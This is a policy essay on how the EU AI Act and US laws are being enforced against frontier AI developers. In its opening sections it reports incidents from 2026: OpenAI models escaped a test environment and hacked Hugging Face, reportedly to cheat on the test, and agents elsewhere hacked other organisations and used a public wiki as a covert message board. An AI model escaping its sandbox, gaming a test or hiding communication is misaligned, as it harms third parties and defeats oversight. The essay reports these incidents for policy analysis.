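In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, including its flagship, Sol. The models escaped the test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test. OpenAI took days to notice, according to the complaint four nonprofits filed in November.

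Officials learned of the break-in from OpenAI. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them before going public, as had Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems (Euronext). Even by that account, the Commission knew only what the developers chose to reveal.

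Two more OpenAI incidents came to light in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the dates.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | Notice before publication |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Notice before publication |
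| OpenAI agents use a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | An incident report, on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, which distributes software, in May | Researchers published it on 11 September | No formal report as of September |

The RubyGems attack is the most troubling case for anyone relying on mandatory reports, because outside researchers made it public four months after it happened. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the attack and was in contact with OpenAI but had no formal incident report.

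The failure to report may not have breached the Act. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A model that breaks into a server and copies a file may have caused none of these. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

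### What the law allowed in July

In July, European law already required OpenAI to report serious incidents, but the Commission couldn't yet penalise a company for failing to do so. The Act had given developers a year's grace between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement, so the Commission could have done little before August if OpenAI had not reported.

California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but it probably didn't require a report of what happened at Hugging Face. The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

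No federal statute specifically covered the incident. Prosecutors could have tried to use ordinary hacking law, but they would have had to prove that somebody meant to break in. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report certain incidents to Homeland Security and preserve the model's weights and activity records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Even if a report came late, investigators could use the records to reconstruct what the model had done.

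### Restricting a model without a law written for it

American officials had already shown in June that they could act quickly. They ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly within 90 minutes, and the company took both models offline for everyone. The government did not publish its legal basis, but Representative Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department used its export-control authority because of the models' hacking abilities. His account is consistent with Just Security's analysis.

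The episode suggests that governments can act in time without a new statute. But export law was a poor fit for the danger. It controls which foreigners can get a technology, so if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign nationals, an American criminal could have kept using Mythos 5. It also didn't require officials to publish a finding of danger or say when the restriction would end. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would take longer to impose, but they would apply to dangerous uses by anyone and come with a hearing and an expiry date. A purpose-built statute would therefore mainly improve how carefully the government acts.

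### The AI Office and its staff

Before August, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. In March an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the summaries of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). When OpenAI made a welcome offer to give the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, The Decoder pointed out that the EU had no way to require such access.

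The Commission can now insist on compliance, but it has a small staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The two counts may differ in date or in whom they include, but both suggest that roughly 40 people monitor the most dangerous models on the European market.

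Regulators have some help. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the new powers existed, so the testing can't be credited to them. The AI Office has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers, members of the public with complaints, and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could help more than a few extra evaluators would, because the RubyGems case shows how much officials can miss if they hear only from the developer.

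### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies on 1 September, while Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported more than 30 on 26 August.

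Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission sent the requests for information in the week of 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the exact date as 24 August. According to Virkkunen, more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The figure of 30 therefore mostly reflects copyright requests, and Virkkunen didn't say how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

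Those questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. By 11 September, the Commission still wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. A regulator following Ayres and Braithwaite would also start by talking, but the Commission's approach meant that the companies with the best-known incidents might have been answering informal questions while others faced legal ones.

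dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It asked too about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

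### What has followed, and what hasn't

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall, although its spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases".

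This isn't slow by the EU's usual standards. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, about two years after it opened the case.

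Two years is a long time in AI. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still establishing what had happened, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. A decision in late 2028 may concern a model that nobody uses any more. It could still punish the developer and clarify the law for everyone else, but it couldn't prevent harm from that model.

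Some of the delay is built into the law. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission has to send another before it can fine the company for not responding. It will also normally hold talks before it orders a company to change or withdraw a model. These steps protect companies from hasty decisions and may produce better remedies, but they work much better when a company has failed to provide a document than when its model is attacking other people's computers.

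The Commission may also have to argue that the Act applies at all, since lawyers dispute whether it covers these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The companies would probably argue that the Act regulates models placed on the European market, whereas the break-ins happened during the developers' internal tests. If a court accepted that argument, the EU would have little authority over what models do in such tests.

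Supporters of stronger enforcement want the Commission to escalate from information requests to evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market. Uuk describes an open letter whose backers include three policy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories add that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. This seems the more urgent request, since a fine for a false statement is useful only if someone can tell that the statement was false.

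### The rules the EU postponed

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and controlling critical infrastructure. These rules depend on how a system is used, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. They were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

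The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. National governments weren't ready either. Each was supposed to name a single contact point for market surveillance by August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing that Yicai cites.

The postponement did not change the frontier rules, and the same law added a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, effective from December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act*). So the law wasn't a general retreat from regulation. But companies that prepared for the original date spent money earlier than they had to. Those that waited lost nothing, and they will wait again if they expect the next date to move.

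A country that wants binding rules quickly would do better to start with the few frontier developers. The EU needed one office to supervise a few dozen companies for frontier models, and that office began work on time, whereas the rules for high-risk uses needed 27 governments and a large body of standards.

### What compliance costs

Opponents of binding rules stress the cost of compliance. For a large developer, paperwork is a minor part of that cost, and delay is the stronger objection. Suppose a frontier law required 100 extra staff at $500,000 each a year, or $50 million in all. A developer with annual revenue of $68 billion would spend less than 0.1 percent of that revenue on the extra staff. If the law also caused a 30-day delay to a model that would earn $10 million a day, the developer would lose $300 million, six times the annual cost of the staff.

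For a start-up with $50 million in revenue, however, the same staff would cost the entire $50 million. This is the best argument for thresholds that exempt small companies from the more expensive duties, even though those thresholds can also exempt a dangerous model.

Enforcement of the AI Act is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on investment. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European and American technology companies before and after that date. After the law took effect, European companies had fewer funding rounds and raised less money in each, relative to American companies.

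Other studies found that the GDPR affected products and competition. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones then fell by half. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European users in the week after enforcement began, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated.

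These costs are real, but the investment study measures the gap in investment between Europe and the United States. If some investors moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, the gap overstates Europe's loss because it also includes the rise in American investment. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have had few users or have misused people's data.

The bigger difference is who has to comply. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, however small. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties and SB 53's framework duty apply to a handful of companies that can spend billions on a model. The GDPR studies are therefore a warning about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will affect thousands of ordinary businesses, but weaker evidence against duties for frontier developers.

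Voluntary arrangements can also delay products, as OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 showed. Delays under published rules should therefore be compared with delays that officials negotiate privately, and published rules at least let developers plan ahead.

### Whether developers would move abroad

A developer can't escape the AI Act by moving out of Europe, because the Act covers foreign companies that supply AI to the European market. The developer can only stop selling there or release its models there later than elsewhere. European users might then lose access to a good product without being any safer, since an uncontrolled model could still break into European computers from abroad.

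Companies might also treat European rules as local paperwork, and Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether they will. The GDPR changed business practices worldwide because companies had to rebuild the systems that handle data, and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Some argue that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

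The second argument is more convincing for duties such as protecting a model's weights, because a developer can't secure them for Europe alone. The first fits reporting and disclosure better. European law will probably change how developers build models only where it sets requirements for the model itself or the company's security, and only if the European market is valuable enough to keep.

Relocation is a more serious worry when a law restricts development rather than sales. If California required a licence before each large training run, a developer could consider training in another state or country. SB 53 gives it little reason to, because moving a data centre would cost far more than publishing a framework. The risk of relocation therefore grows with the strictness of the law, and is a better argument against one country's ban on training than against disclosure or incident reporting.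 Even with a ban, a developer would have to find another country with enough chips and electricity, and the American government could use export controls to limit what the developer took with it.

### Fifty sets of rules or one

In the United States, much of the argument about cost concerns state laws. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for federal preemption on the grounds that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. The order also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

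States reply that preemption would remove protections before Congress had enacted any. Forty attorneys general from both parties made this argument in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from a budget bill.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan attempted a compromise in a draft they published in June 2026. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but would have left states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group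 Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

For frontier developers, existing state laws conflict less than the White House implies. A company that reports a safety incident within 72 hours, for example, meets both New York's deadline and California's longer one. It still has to deal with two agencies and two definitions of an incident, which costs money. The laws would truly conflict if one state forbade what another required. The start-ups the order mentions are mostly exempt from the costlier duties in these laws, though not from every state law on AI.

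The White House's argument would be stronger if 20 or 30 states adopted frontier laws with different tests and audits, because one federal standard would then save a lot of duplicated work. But if Congress displaced state laws for three years and the federal regulator needed 18 months to begin (the delay in the SAFE AI Act's draft), nobody would enforce detailed rules for half of that period. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

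### Twenty jurisdictions with little power over developers

Most other governments are much further from enforcing anything against a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent were in binding law. The mapping covered four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects and eleven had provisions on all four, but only five had more than one provision on each.

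Binding provisions are often vague. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and most existing definitions are in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least legal effect. Four in five of the bodies responsible for governing general-purpose AI received their mandates before it was a regulatory category. They tend to supervise businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, and have no direct authority over the company that trained the model.

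Nearly all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions address what a person does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do, so officials usually have to wait for someone to misuse it before they can act. A government in this position could discover that a model helps novices make pathogens but be able only to publish the result.

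This lends some support to the analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument the paper discusses. Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people deploy AI, because they have little influence over American and Chinese developers. He also considers European enforcement politically fragile. But the EU, which hosts no frontier developer by the paper's definition, has made OpenAI and Anthropic answer its questions, so access to a large market evidently gives a government some leverage. A small country would have to combine its market with others' to have the same leverage.

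### What would count as success by the end of 2028

If an AI Act investigation opened in December 2026 and took as long as the case against X, the first fine would come in December 2028. The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of enforcement in the first two years. The table lists better measures, most of them for the EU because its enforcement is furthest along.

| Test | Success | Failure |
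|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers report serious incidents and near misses within days | Researchers and journalists keep finding incidents that officials hadn't heard about |
| Verification | The AI Office tests leading models itself and finds problems that developers missed or left out | It still relies on documents that companies wrote |
| Completed cases | At least one 2026 incident leads to a binding commitment, an order or a fine that survives in court | The Commission is still exchanging letters, or a court rules that the Act doesn't cover internal testing |
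| Emergencies | Officials can restrict a dangerous function within days and explain why | They act too late, or quickly but under secret orders |
| Deadlines | The high-risk rules apply in December 2027 and August 2028 | Legislators postpone them again |
| Cost | Models reach Europe within weeks of their release elsewhere, and small companies keep entering the market | Developers withhold models for months with no measurable gain in safety |

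The American test is simpler. By the end of 2028, Congress should either have passed a frontier AI law and have a working regulator enforcing it, or have left the states free to enforce their own laws. Overriding state laws without an effective federal replacement would be a clear failure, however much it saved developers.

The share of serious incidents that regulators learn about from the developer before anyone else finds them would be a more informative measure of enforcement than a count of catastrophes or reported incidents. Catastrophes are rare, so two years without one could be luck. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but better reporting would raise that number even if models were becoming safer.
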